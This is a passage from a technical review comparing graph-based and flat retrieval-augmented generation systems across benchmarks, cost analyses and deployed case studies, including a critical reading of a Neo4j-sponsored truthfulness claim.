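*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, June 2026) avoided the problem of unequal collections and most of the problem of extraction errors. It used STaRK-Prime, a medical dataset of about 129,000 diseases, drugs, genes and other entities. Each entity has a text description, and an existing knowledge graph records 8.1 million relations between them. One question asks for a gene that is involved in vesicle transport, sits in a particular part of the chromosome and takes part in a particular immune pathway.

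Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question with a list of entities. The main score is mean reciprocal rank, the average across questions of 1 divided by the position of the first correct entity.

| | First entity correct | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval over descriptions | 61.5% | 0.677 |
| Flat retrieval, with direct relations written into each description | 69.7% | 0.753 |
| Existing graph only | 13.8% | 0.154 |
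| Flat retrieval plus a graph extracted from the descriptions | 56.0% | 0.616 |
| Flat retrieval plus the existing graph, best setting | 65.1% | 0.707 |
| Agent with query-rewriting, search and reranking tools | 65.1% | 0.723 |
| Agent with flat search only | 68.8% | 0.755 |
| Agent with flat search and a graph tool | 60.6% | 0.683 |

The agent with a single flat search tool had the highest mean reciprocal rank, and adding a graph tool lowered its score. This is the strongest evidence that an agent can make a graph unnecessary, because the graph was ready-made and far more reliable than one a language model would extract.

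But the agent barely beat a much simpler system, which copied each entity's direct relations into its description and searched once. The percentages fit a test of 109 questions, in which case the simpler system's first entity was correct on one more question than the agent's. Adding the relations to the text raised flat retrieval's score from 0.677 to 0.753, so they helped even without a graph search.

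The graph tool probably lowered the agent's score because it added so much text. It returned up to 100 paths around each of several entities, written out as triples, which nearly doubled the text the agent read to 466,000 tokens per question. After the researchers removed duplicates, grouped relations that joined the same two entities and let the tool return more paths, the agent's score recovered to 0.732.

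Retrieving more evidence did not improve answers proportionally. When the flat-search agent sent several queries at once and skipped documents it had already seen, the share of correct entities among its results rose from 83.8% to 94.4%, but its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.755 to 0.600. At its largest setting, the system that combined flat retrieval with the graph retrieved 83.5% of the correct entities, but the model included only 47.9% in its answers. On average, the entities it included appeared 10.5% of the way through the text, and those it missed appeared 36.8% of the way through. Chen and colleagues also found that the model preferred well-known entities and often gave one answer when a question had several.

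Repeated search can also retrieve more text than fits in the model's context window. When asked why prostate cancer cases rise in California's farming areas, the agent searched 13 times, exceeded the window's limit five times, and returned an incomplete answer.

### A cheap graph with models from 2026

*When Connectivity Misleads* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested the most recent models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions about 100,195 web documents. Its agent, SCI, collects up to 1,000 documents per query in a folder, where the model can read them or search them by keyword. The agent's graph links documents that mention the same entities. A small extraction program finds the entities, so building the graph needs no large language model and produces no triples.

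| Accuracy (%) | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent without a graph | 88.9 | 93.9 | 90.1 |
| AtlasNav, an agent with a graph | 79.4 | 93.6 | 91.2 |
| SCI | 91.1 | 95.3 | 94.9 |

SCI beat the best agent without a graph by 1.4 to 4.8 points, much less than the leads in the April benchmark. AtlasNav, which also has a graph, did worse than the best text-only agent on two of the three models. Agents that use current models can evidently answer most of these questions from text alone, and a graph helps only if the search uses it well.

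Personalized PageRank, the algorithm in HippoRAG, did not use SCI's graph especially well. It put 21.9% of the needed documents in the first ten results, compared with 20.8% for embedding search, but only 74.1% in the first 1,000, compared with 77.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to its bias toward well-connected documents, which receive probability along many routes whether or not they are relevant. To test this, they added random links to irrelevant documents that PageRank had ranked between 11th and 100th. The average rank of those documents rose from 51st to 25th, and 15% of them entered the top ten.

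Their own method scores a document by the strongest single path to it, *M*, and divides by the square root of *b*, the probability that an undirected walk would visit the document anyway:

$$S=\frac{M}{\sqrt{b}}$$

Suppose a well-connected document has *M* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.0009, and an obscure one has *M* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.0001. Dividing *M* by the square root of *b* gives the first a score of 0.06/0.03 = 2 and the second 0.03/0.01 = 3, so the obscure document ranks higher although its path is weaker. This method put 26.5% of the needed documents in the first ten results and 78.2% in the first 1,000, the latter only one percentage point more than embedding search.

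The graph therefore did more to move useful documents to the top of the folder than to add new ones. A tool for exploring links from a chosen document had the same effect. The model used it on 511 questions, and the tool added only 67 needed documents to the folder, but it also showed the model 372 that were already there and that the model had never seen listed.

On a sample of 100 questions, SCI answered 93 correctly. When the researchers replaced its map of links between documents with a plain list, it answered 83. Both versions still used the graph to rank documents, so the test does not measure the graph's full effect. It does suggest why SCI benefited from a graph when the medical agent did not. SCI's model saw ten short previews per query, with the links between them, and could then choose which documents to open. The medical agent received hundreds of thousands of tokens of descriptions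 and triples and had to find the answer in them.

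## Measured costs of indexing and querying

A graph-based system costs money at three points: when it builds the index, when it answers a question and when someone adds documents. If the index costs *I*, each answer costs *q*, and users ask *N* questions before the index goes out of use, then

$$\text{cost per question}=\frac{I}{N}+q$$

The average cost per question is *I*/*N* + *q*, where *I* is the cost of building and updating the index, *N* is the number of questions, and *q* is the cost of answering each one. A flat index has a very small *I* because it needs only an embedding model, so a graph compares worst when it gets few questions. With enough questions, *I*/*N* shrinks to almost nothing and the average cost is close to *q*.

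### Building the index

In 2025, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues counted the tokens that Llama-3.3-70B read and wrote while each system indexed the 11,656 MuSiQue passages. The passages total about 1.27 million tokens, according to *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a study of what multi-hop retrieval systems cost to run. The last column divides each system's input tokens by that total.

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input per token of text |
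|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 1.7 million | 0.2 million | 1.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 9.2 million | 3.0 million | 7 |
| LightRAG | 68.5 million | 18.3 million | 54 |
| GraphRAG | 115.5 million | 36.1 million | 91 |

GraphRAG's model reads 91 tokens for every token in the collection, partly because MuSiQue's passages are short, at about 109 tokens each. The program sends its instructions and examples with every passage, then prompts the model to find missed entities, merge descriptions and write reports. Longer passages would spread the instructions and examples over more text. This effect appears with HippoRAG 2, whose model used 9.6 tokens (input and output) per token of text on MuSiQue, but between 5 and 6 in tests by Han and colleagues, who used 256-token passages.

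*ConRAG* (2026), which proposes a graph that needs fewer resources, reports much higher totals for MuSiQue, at 29.7 million tokens for HippoRAG 2 and 263 million for LightRAG. Its document collection may have been larger. The ratio varies less than the totals, with LightRAG using about seven times as many tokens as HippoRAG 2 in the developers' count and about nine times as many in this one.

Dollar costs vary even more than token counts. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues indexed MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini for under $2, using OpenAI's discounted overnight service. GraphRAG's tokens would cost under $25 at the same prices. *The Commercial Tax* estimates that indexing a terabyte with GraphRAG would cost $428,000 or $4.6 million, depending on the configuration, equivalent to about $2.40 or $26 for MuSiQue. *CausalRAG2* (2026) puts GraphRAG's cost at $0.0034 per 1,000 tokens of text, or about $4.30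 for a collection the size of MuSiQue.

The terabyte figures assume that cost grows in proportion to the amount of text. *The Commercial Tax* calls this assumption almost certainly wrong, since extraction and clustering may cost more per megabyte as a graph gets denser. A widely repeated estimate of $33,000 for a five-gigabyte legal case has the same weakness, since it matches the result of scaling up a price of $21 for 3.2 megabytes of HotpotQA text in proportion to size.

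Graphs take longer to build than flat indexes. On MultiHop-RAG's news articles, Han and colleagues took 135 seconds to build a flat index, 5,560 for GraphRAG and 7,702 for a simpler graph of triples. Storage differed much less, at 127, 165 and 117 megabytes respectively. According to *Position* (2026), Edge and colleagues spent 281 minutes indexing about a million tokens with GPT-4.

Indexing times are a poor guide to which design is cheaper. In *LinearRAG* (2025), the original HippoRAG took 936 seconds to index, less than RAPTOR's 1,324 and LightRAG's 4,933. In *GraphRAG-Bench* (2025, not the question set of the same name by Xiang and colleagues), HippoRAG was the slowest of the four systems, at 4,695 seconds against 1,797 for GraphRAG. These rankings can easily change with the number of model calls a program sends at once.

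### Answering a question

Xiang and colleagues report the average number of tokens per question on their set of novels:

| System | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Flat retrieval | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 |
| RAPTOR | 3,441 |
| HippoRAG | 7,208 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 100,832 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 331,375 |

The large numbers are uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xiang and colleagues give about 10,000 tokens for LightRAG and at most 40,000 for global search. In *ConRAG*, LightRAG's prompts on MuSiQue average 7,484 tokens, which is consistent with the 10,000 figure. Han and colleagues measured 9,770 tokens for local search on news articles, a quarter of the figure above. The near tie between flat retrieval and HippoRAG 2 is better supported, since their average prompt lengths in *ConRAG* are also almost identical (2,242 and 2,245 tokens).

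The cost of global search varies widely with the size of the collection, because it reads every summary at one level of the hierarchy and larger collections have more summaries. In *LiteRAG* (2026), its cost rose from $0.0031 to $0.0679 per question as the collection grew from 40 documents to 1,280, and the wait rose from 8.6 seconds to 163 seconds. DRIFT search cost at least $0.62 and took over 139 seconds at every size. In *CausalRAG2*, global search cost $0.00068, only a third more than local search at $0.00051.

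The other systems retrieve faster. *GraphRAG-Bench* reports average retrieval times of 0.02 seconds for RAPTOR, 2.4 for HippoRAG, 14 for LightRAG and 45 for GraphRAG. *LinearRAG* also reports that RAPTOR is faster than HippoRAG, and HippoRAG faster than LightRAG.

### When the index dominates the bill

The small prompt sizes listed for HippoRAG 2 leave out the model call that filters its triples. Han and colleagues counted the tokens used at every stage on two other benchmarks, LongBench-v2, which has questions about very long documents, and LoCoMo, which has questions about long conversation histories. All figures are in millions of tokens.

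| | LongBench-v2, flat | LongBench-v2, HippoRAG 2 | LoCoMo, flat | LoCoMo, HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the graph | 0 | 184.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Embedding | 32.3 | 34.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model calls during retrieval | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Writing answers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Total | 32.9 | 220.6 | 4.9 | 17.4 |

LongBench-v2 has about 150 times as much text as LoCoMo and far fewer questions, so building the graph accounts for 84% of the tokens HippoRAG 2 uses on it. On LoCoMo, building the graph uses almost no tokens, and filtering triples accounts for 65% of the total.

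In both tests the filter used 2.4 times as many tokens as the reader. Once the index exists, a HippoRAG 2 question therefore takes about 3.4 times as many tokens as a flat-index question, however many questions are asked. On LoCoMo, HippoRAG 2 scored 52.5 overall, compared with 51.1 for the flat index. RAPTOR used 4.2 million tokens there, fewer than the flat index, because its summaries are shorter than the original passages, but it scored 50.2.

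The token totals also understate the difference in cost on LongBench-v2, because nearly all of the flat index's tokens went through an embedding model. The rates in *The Commercial Tax* work out at 2 to 15 cents per million tokens for embedding, while *RAGU* prices GPT-4o input at $2.50 per million.

### A worked example

*RAGU* also reports that running an open model on a rented graphics processor costs about $1 an hour at 2,000 tokens a second, which works out to about 14 cents per million tokens.

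Suppose a company indexes a collection the size of MuSiQue at that rate. HippoRAG 2's 12.2 million tokens cost $1.71, and embedding adds about 10 cents, so *I* is $1.81. Suppose also that the reader gets ten passages, about 2,500 tokens, and that the filter uses 2.4 times as many, or 6,000. Then *q* is 8,500 tokens, or $0.00119. For 1,000 questions,

$$\frac{1.81}{1000}+0.00119=\$0.0030\text{ per question}$$

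The table gives the same calculation for a flat index, which skips the filter, and for GraphRAG's local search, using Han and colleagues' figure of 9,770 tokens per question.

| Cost per 1,000 questions | 100 questions asked | 1,000 asked | 100,000 asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval | $1.35 | $0.45 | $0.35 |
| HippoRAG 2 | $19.29 | $3.00 | $1.21 |
| GraphRAG, local search | $214.57 | $22.69 | $1.58 |

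With 100 questions, GraphRAG costs about 160 times as much as flat retrieval. With 100,000 questions, it costs less than five times as much, and its cost is close to that of HippoRAG 2. For a collection this small, all these costs are trivial compared with the cost of an hour of work. For ten gigabytes of text, if costs grow in proportion, the GraphRAG index would cost about $38,000 and HippoRAG 2's about $3,000, while embedding alone would cost between $46 and $346.

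The choice of model can affect indexing cost as much as the choice of system. *RAGU* estimates that indexing costs $0.10 per document for GraphRAG and about $0.001 for competing systems, but it prices GraphRAG on GPT-4o and the others on a rented processor. GPT-4o's input price is 18 times the rented rate, so most of the hundredfold gap comes from the model.

### HippoRAG against IRCoT

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2024) report that HippoRAG is 10 to 30 times cheaper than IRCoT at question time and 6 to 13 times faster, though the abstract gives the cost ratio as 10 to 20. These ratios come from retrieval on 1,000 questions with GPT-3.5, where HippoRAG cost $0.10 and took 3 minutes, and IRCoT cost $1 to $3 and took 20 to 40 minutes, depending on the number of rounds.

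Indexing 10,000 passages for HippoRAG cost about $15, which IRCoT didn't need to spend. On a collection of that size, the whole test of 1,000 questions would therefore have cost $15.10 with HippoRAG and $1 to $3 with IRCoT. Setting the two costs per question equal gives the number of questions at which HippoRAG catches up:

$$N=\frac{I_{\text{HippoRAG}}-I_{\text{IRCoT}}}{q_{\text{IRCoT}}-q_{\text{HippoRAG}}}$$

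HippoRAG costs $15 to index and $0.10 per 1,000 questions. If IRCoT costs $3 per 1,000 questions, HippoRAG breaks even after 15/(0.003 − 0.0001), or about 5,200 questions. If IRCoT costs $1, it breaks even after about 16,700. OpenAI's next version of GPT-3.5 cut the indexing cost to $8, but a price cut also lowers IRCoT's cost, so the break-even point hardly changes unless the model that builds the index is cheaper than the one that answers the questions.

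The comparison leaves out the cost of having a language model write the answer, which both systems also incur. If that took 1,000 tokens per question at GPT-3.5's price of $1 per million tokens, HippoRAG would cost $1.10 per 1,000 questions and IRCoT $2 to $4, making IRCoT about two to four times as expensive instead of 10 to 30 times.

HippoRAG 2 may well cost more per question than IRCoT, although the original HippoRAG cost less. At $0.10 per 1,000 questions, the original's model call can't have used more than about 100 tokens, and by the same arithmetic IRCoT used at most 1,000 to 3,000. HippoRAG 2 replaces that call with a filter that uses roughly 6,000 tokens.

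Recent agents change the comparison again because they read far more than IRCoT did. The medical agent described earlier read roughly 240,000 tokens per question with flat search alone. At that rate, about 50 questions use as many tokens as HippoRAG 2 needs to index MuSiQue. Compared with such an agent, a graph index can quickly save more tokens than it took to build, if one graph search gives equally good answers.

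### Microsoft's figures for LazyGraphRAG

Microsoft made three claims about cost when it announced LazyGraphRAG, which calls no language model until someone asks a question:

- Indexing costs the same as for a flat index, and 0.1% of what full GraphRAG costs.
- At its lowest setting, a question costs about as much as with flat retrieval and over 700 times less than global search, with answers of comparable quality on broad questions.
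- At 4% of global search's cost per question, it beats every competitor on both broad and narrow questions.

The rates in *The Commercial Tax* allow a rough check of Microsoft's indexing claim. Embedding ten gigabytes costs $46 to $346, and building a GraphRAG index costs $4,280 to $46,000, so embedding costs between 0.1% and 8% as much. The saving is large even at 8%, but Microsoft's figure of 0.1% matches only the ratio of the cheapest embedding service to the most expensive GraphRAG configuration.

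The 700-fold figure depends heavily on the test conditions. LazyGraphRAG's lowest setting uses a low-cost model at every step, so part of the saving comes from the model, which global search could use too. Microsoft ran the test on 5,590 news articles. Global search gets more expensive as a collection grows, while LazyGraphRAG's budget of relevance tests stays fixed, so the ratio would be much smaller for a few dozen documents.

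The 4% figure is more useful because a more advanced model writes the answers at that setting. But the quality claims are based on a model judge's preferences over 100 generated questions, and Microsoft's announcement gives no token counts or prices, so readers can't recompute the ratios. Xiang and colleagues tested LazyGraphRAG's accuracy but not its cost. On the novels, LazyGraphRAG scored 51.7 on single facts, against 60.9 for reranked flat retrieval, and 49.2 on complex reasoning, against 42.9.

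Microsoft estimates that extracting the graph makes up roughly 75% of GraphRAG's indexing cost. FastGraphRAG skips that step but still produces community summaries, so its index should cost about a quarter as much.

### Adding a document

New documents are easiest to add to a flat index. *TechRAG* (2026), a system for engineering papers, processes only the new files and appends them to its vector and keyword indexes, without having to change anything already stored.

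HippoRAG 2 can add documents without rebuilding its graph, because it only adds new nodes and edges. It uses an average of about 1,050 tokens per passage on MuSiQue, so indexing 100 new passages would cost about 1.5 cents at the rented rate. LightRAG can also add documents without a rebuild, but it uses about 7,400 tokens per passage.

GraphRAG has to redo more work when a document is added. If a new article reports that Quantum Systems has sold NeoChip, a model has to extract the sale and rewrite both companies' descriptions, the report on their community, and possibly the reports on the larger communities that contain it. The new edges may also move one of the companies to a different community, which makes a second set of reports out of date.

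Until version 1.0, in December 2024, GraphRAG users had to index everything again whenever their documents changed. Microsoft then added an update command that merges new content into the existing index. The program also stores earlier model responses, so repeated calls cost nothing. Microsoft says the command also resolves the problem of new content changing the communities, but gives no figures for what an update costs. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes methods that cluster entities into communities as still needing a full rebuild, which is too strong for GraphRAG since version 1.0.

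RAPTOR's tree has a similar problem, since new passages can change the clusters. *EraRAG* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar tree that can grow without being rebuilt. The program draws random planes through the space of embeddings and groups passages by which side of each plane they fall on. It keeps the planes and uses them to assign each new passage to a group. A model then rewrites only that group's summary and the summaries above it.

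One study of index updates indexed half of a collection, then added the rest in ten steps of 5%. It reports that updates took up to ten times less time and fewer tokens than in existing graph systems. Much of that gain comes from the test schedule. A system that rebuilds at every step indexes 50% of the collection, then 55%, and so on up to 100%, for a total of 8.25 times the whole collection, while a system that only appends indexes it once.

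The same schedule gives a rough estimate for GraphRAG. If GraphRAG reuses stored responses for extraction, which is 75% of the cost, and rewrites every report at each step, the total is 0.75 + 0.25 × 8.25, or about 2.8 times the cost of indexing everything once. A company that adds documents every day would do better to update the index weekly or use LazyGraphRAG, which has no summaries to rewrite and which Microsoft recommends for streaming data.

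## Reports from systems in use

Most of the tests described so far use Wikipedia or other text that researchers collected for the purpose. Organizations deciding whether to pay for a graph have much less evidence about what it would do for their own documents. Three studies from 2026 tried graphs on working records. A fourth, funded by the graph database company Neo4j, used Wikipedia, and Neo4j now cites it to promote graphs to businesses.

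*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* describes the only one of the four systems that is in regular use. It runs at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. *Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Project Management* (Navarro-Bringas, 2026) reports tests of a prototype on the UK government's yearly data about its major projects. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes a system built to search Swiss company notices. *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run for Neo4j at the UK's National Innovation Centre for Data (NICD).

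| | X-ray facility | UK projects | Swiss companies | NICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50, by a language model | 20, by the researcher | 60, by the researchers | 510, by crowd workers |
| Comparison without a graph | Keyword search, alone or with embeddings | Embedding search, reordered with BM25 | Keyword search, embedding search and both together | An agent with embedding search |
| Graders | Claude models | GPT-4o-mini, plus nine experts on 10 questions | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
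| Source of the graph | A language model's extraction | Published tables | Registry fields, plus names extracted by a model | Article titles, sections and links |

All four groups designed their own graphs, so none of these results is a test of Microsoft's GraphRAG or of HippoRAG.

### An optional graph at an X-ray facility

When the facility's beam fails, a logbook entry may describe the symptom, while a maintenance request from days earlier records the fault that caused it. A language model extracted a graph of 96,517 nodes and 84,222 edges from six collections of such records. The graph's relations include "caused by" and "resolved by", so a search can go from a symptom to its cause and then to the repair.

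Staff asked the system roughly eight questions a day over two months. By default, it combines keyword and embedding search and reranks the results. It uses the graph only in an optional mode.

For the test, GPT-5.4 wrote questions from sampled records and broke each reference answer into separate facts. Claude models then checked how many of the essential facts each system's answer contained.

| | Essential facts included (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Accuracy (%) |
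|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 63.8 | 11.2 | 58.8 |
| Keywords and embeddings | 65.5 | 9.4 | 65.0 |
| Keywords and embeddings, with retries | 66.1 | 7.9 | 60.6 |
| Keywords, embeddings and graph | 69.1 | 11.3 | 61.9 |
| Keywords, embeddings and graph, with retries | 70.3 | 8.7 | 64.1 |

The two versions with a graph included the most essential facts, about four points more than the same systems without one. None of the differences on this measure were statistically significant, and the most accurate system had no graph.

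The 6.4-point loss from removing the graph, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate test on only 19 of the 50 questions, which the researchers chose to favor hard ones. Accuracy was 15 of 19 both with and without the graph. If the true loss were 6.4 points and other questions varied as much as these, a test would need about 77 questions for the 95% interval to exclude zero, and about 160 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the loss.

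The questions may also make the graph look less useful than it is. A question that a model writes from one record tends to share that record's words, and keyword search usually ranked a correct record first. The facility built the graph for the harder task of tracing a fault through several records.

Replacing the reranker lowered the score by 32.8 points. No other change to a single component had a statistically reliable effect. The substitute failed to produce a usable ranking for most questions, so the drop is larger than what a reranker adds to a working system. The facility's researchers still advise other organizations to invest in reranking before adding more elaborate components.

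### Lists and rankings

Project managers often ask for lists, such as every project in one department, or for rankings, such as the projects furthest over budget. The UK data suit these questions because the published tables already have columns for the project, department and year. Navarro-Bringas used a script to turn four years of tables into a graph, without extracting anything from text. For each question, a language model wrote a database query and answered from the records the query returned. The comparison system searched the same records as text.

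The automatic grader's correctness scores were almost the same, at 0.70 for the graph system and 0.71 for flat retrieval. The graph system took about twice as long to answer, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 3.6.

Nine project management professionals and academics then compared answers to ten of the questions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the graph's answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 and the flat system's 3.42. Their preferences depended heavily on the type of question:

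| Two questions of each type | Preferred graph | Preferred flat | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Rankings | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons between years | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Summaries | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Searches for a term | 1 | 10 | 7 |

The graph system's lead comes entirely from four of the ten questions. On the other six, the experts preferred the flat system 23 times and the graph system 15 times. The 90 judgments are also weaker evidence than 90 independent ones would be, because nine people judged the same ten pairs of answers.

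The experts and the automatic grader probably disagreed because they treated omissions differently. Leaving one project out of a list lowers an automatic score only slightly, but a manager may no longer trust the list. For searches for a term, the automatic grader rated the graph system's answers as far more relevant than the flat system's (0.49 to 0.18), but the experts mostly preferred the flat system's answers.

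A spreadsheet or an ordinary database can rank records by cost by sorting a column. Navarro-Bringas tested neither, so the result supports querying structured records as records, whether or not they are in a graph.

The Swiss system has the same advantage. Someone might ask for the top ten cryptocurrency companies in Zurich by capital. Retrieving the passages most similar to that question can't produce a reliable ranking, but a query can filter companies by city and sort them. The collection has about seven million records, with notices in German, French and Italian. On the researchers' 60 questions, the correctness scores, from 0 to 1, were:

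| | Correctness |
|---|---|
| Best flat system (keywords and embeddings) | 0.26 |
| Graph, without the ability to search again | 0.55 |
| Graph of registry fields only | 0.55 |
| Full system | 0.83 |

The full system scored three times as high as the best flat one, but it also had an agent that could make up to four attempts and change its approach when a search failed. Without that ability, the graph system still scored twice as high as flat retrieval. The flat systems were weak, with a small embedding model and no reranker. Capozzi and Helbing also chose questions about particular companies and people, which suit a graph of companies and people. Even so, 0.26 is so low that better embeddings alone are unlikely to close the gap.

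Capozzi and Helbing have not tested the system with users, but they found that one error could affect the rest of a conversation. When a company had gone into liquidation, the agent counted its new legal form as a separate, connected company, then repeated the mistake in its next answer.

### Existing records and extracted graphs

Three of the four graphs here came wholly or partly from existing structure, unlike the graphs in GraphRAG and HippoRAG. A registry field that identifies a company is usually more reliable than a name a model extracted from a paragraph, and filling in the graph from such fields requires no model calls.

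The facility's graph is the only one extracted entirely by a model, and its benefit is the least certain. Extraction may not be the cause, because the facility also compared its graph with stronger searches than the Swiss researchers did.

The Swiss study gives a more direct comparison because it tested the same system with and without the extracted data. The system scored 0.55 using registry fields alone and 0.83 after adding the people and companies that GPT-4o mini found in the notices. Some facts, such as the names of creditors and liquidators, appear only in the text. In a check of 120 notices, the model found 96% of the people and 65% of the companies, but only 48% of the links between a person or company and its role. The extracted names were still useful, probably because the registry had already supplied a structure to attach them to.

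The program attaches extracted names to the graph cautiously. It removes punctuation and sorts the parts of each name alphabetically, so "Doe, John" and "John Doe" both become "doejohn" and share a node that links them. "John A. Doe" stays separate. When an extracted name matches a registry entry connected to the same notice, the program deletes the extracted copy and keeps the official one. Memos and emails have no official entries to correct the model's extractions, so results from registries and tables are a poor guide to how a graph would work on ordinary prose.

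### "80% more truthful"

Jim Webber, Neo4j's chief scientist, announced in *Independent study* that GraphRAG makes AI agents "80% more truthful". The article discloses that Neo4j sponsored the research. "GraphRAG" here means a Neo4j database of Wikipedia articles, divided into sections and paragraphs, with the links between them. No language model extracted entities or wrote summaries.

Both agents used GPT-5.4 and were told to answer "unknown" if they couldn't find the information. One had embedding search and a calculator. The other had 11 tools, including embedding search, article title search, and tools for listing an article's sections and reading selected ones. Wedge and colleagues also tested the model with no retrieval. The figures are medians of three runs, so the counts in a column may not add up to 510.

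| 510 questions | Embedding search | Embedding search and graph tools | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 58 | 142 | 174 |
| Wrong or incomplete | 84 | 191 | 301 |
| Declined to answer | 363 | 177 | 35 |
| Strict truthfulness | −31 | −49 | −127 |
| Lenient truthfulness | 35 | 63 | 40.5 |

The strict score adds a point for each fully correct answer and subtracts one for any other attempt. The lenient score adds half a point for an incomplete answer with no errors, subtracts half a point for an answer that mixes right and wrong claims, and subtracts a full point only for an entirely wrong answer.

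The headline's 80% gain comes from the lenient scores, which were 63 with the graph tools and 35 with embedding search. On the strict score, the agent without a graph did better. Both lenient scores are small compared with the maximum of 510, which makes their ratio unstable. Across the three runs, they ranged from 56 to 73 with the graph tools and from 25 to 43 with embedding search, so the gain could be from 30% to 190% depending on which runs are compared.

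The graph tools mainly led the agent to attempt more questions, 333 instead of 142. It found 84 more correct answers, which makes it clearly more useful to someone who checks its answers. Individual answers were barely more reliable, with 43% of attempts fully correct compared with 41% without the tools.

Under the lenient scoring, the graph agent gave 131 answers containing a wrong claim and vector-only retrieval gave 49, although Webber lists "fewer hallucinations" as an advantage over vector-only retrieval. Only the model without retrieval did worse, with 216. Webber also writes that the graph system "successfully answered" 65.3% of the questions, but that is the share it attempted, and it answered 28% fully correctly. The claim about efficiency is fairer, because the graph agent used about 10% more tokens per question but, by a rough calculation, less than half as many per fully correct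 answer.

The agent hardly used the links between articles, and it never used the tool for finding the shortest path between two of them. It mostly searched titles, looked at section headings and summary boxes, and read selected sections. For a question about how many novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad, embedding search found the right period but missed some of the books, while the agent with the extra tools got the right number. The benefit probably came from letting the agent navigate documents by their headings. A system without a graph database could offer the same tools, and Wedge and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

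The researchers had also revised their instructions after early trials to include an example of how to use the title and section tools efficiently. They did not test the tools separately, so the separate effects of the instructions, the headings and the graph are unknown. According to the National Innovation Centre for Data's *Graph-Powered AI Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Answer Accuracy*, the result still needs testing with other datasets and models and in real businesses.

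### Users and unpublished failures

Graph-based retrieval is also commonly used in customer support. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering for E-Commerce Customer Support* (2025) reports that earlier work linking past support tickets in a graph greatly improved retrieval accuracy and answer quality. Neither measure shows whether staff resolve customers' problems faster.

Working records test retrieval in ways that Wikipedia doesn't. The X-ray facility's staff search for equipment codes such as "S-DCCT:CurrentM", which embeddings often handle badly and keyword search matches exactly. But all four studies scored their systems on questions written for a test, not questions that people asked while doing their jobs. At eight questions a day, the facility's staff would have asked about 480 in two months. Grading the answers to those questions with and without the graph would reduce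 the uncertainty from about 13 points either way to less than three, if the results varied as much as they did on the 19 test questions. Someone would first have to establish the correct answers.

Published cases are also likely to be more favorable than typical ones. A company that builds a graph, sees no improvement and goes back to its old index has little reason to write a paper about it, and a vendor has even less reason to publicize a customer's failure. The facility's report is unusual because its researchers reported that they couldn't show that the graph they built helped.
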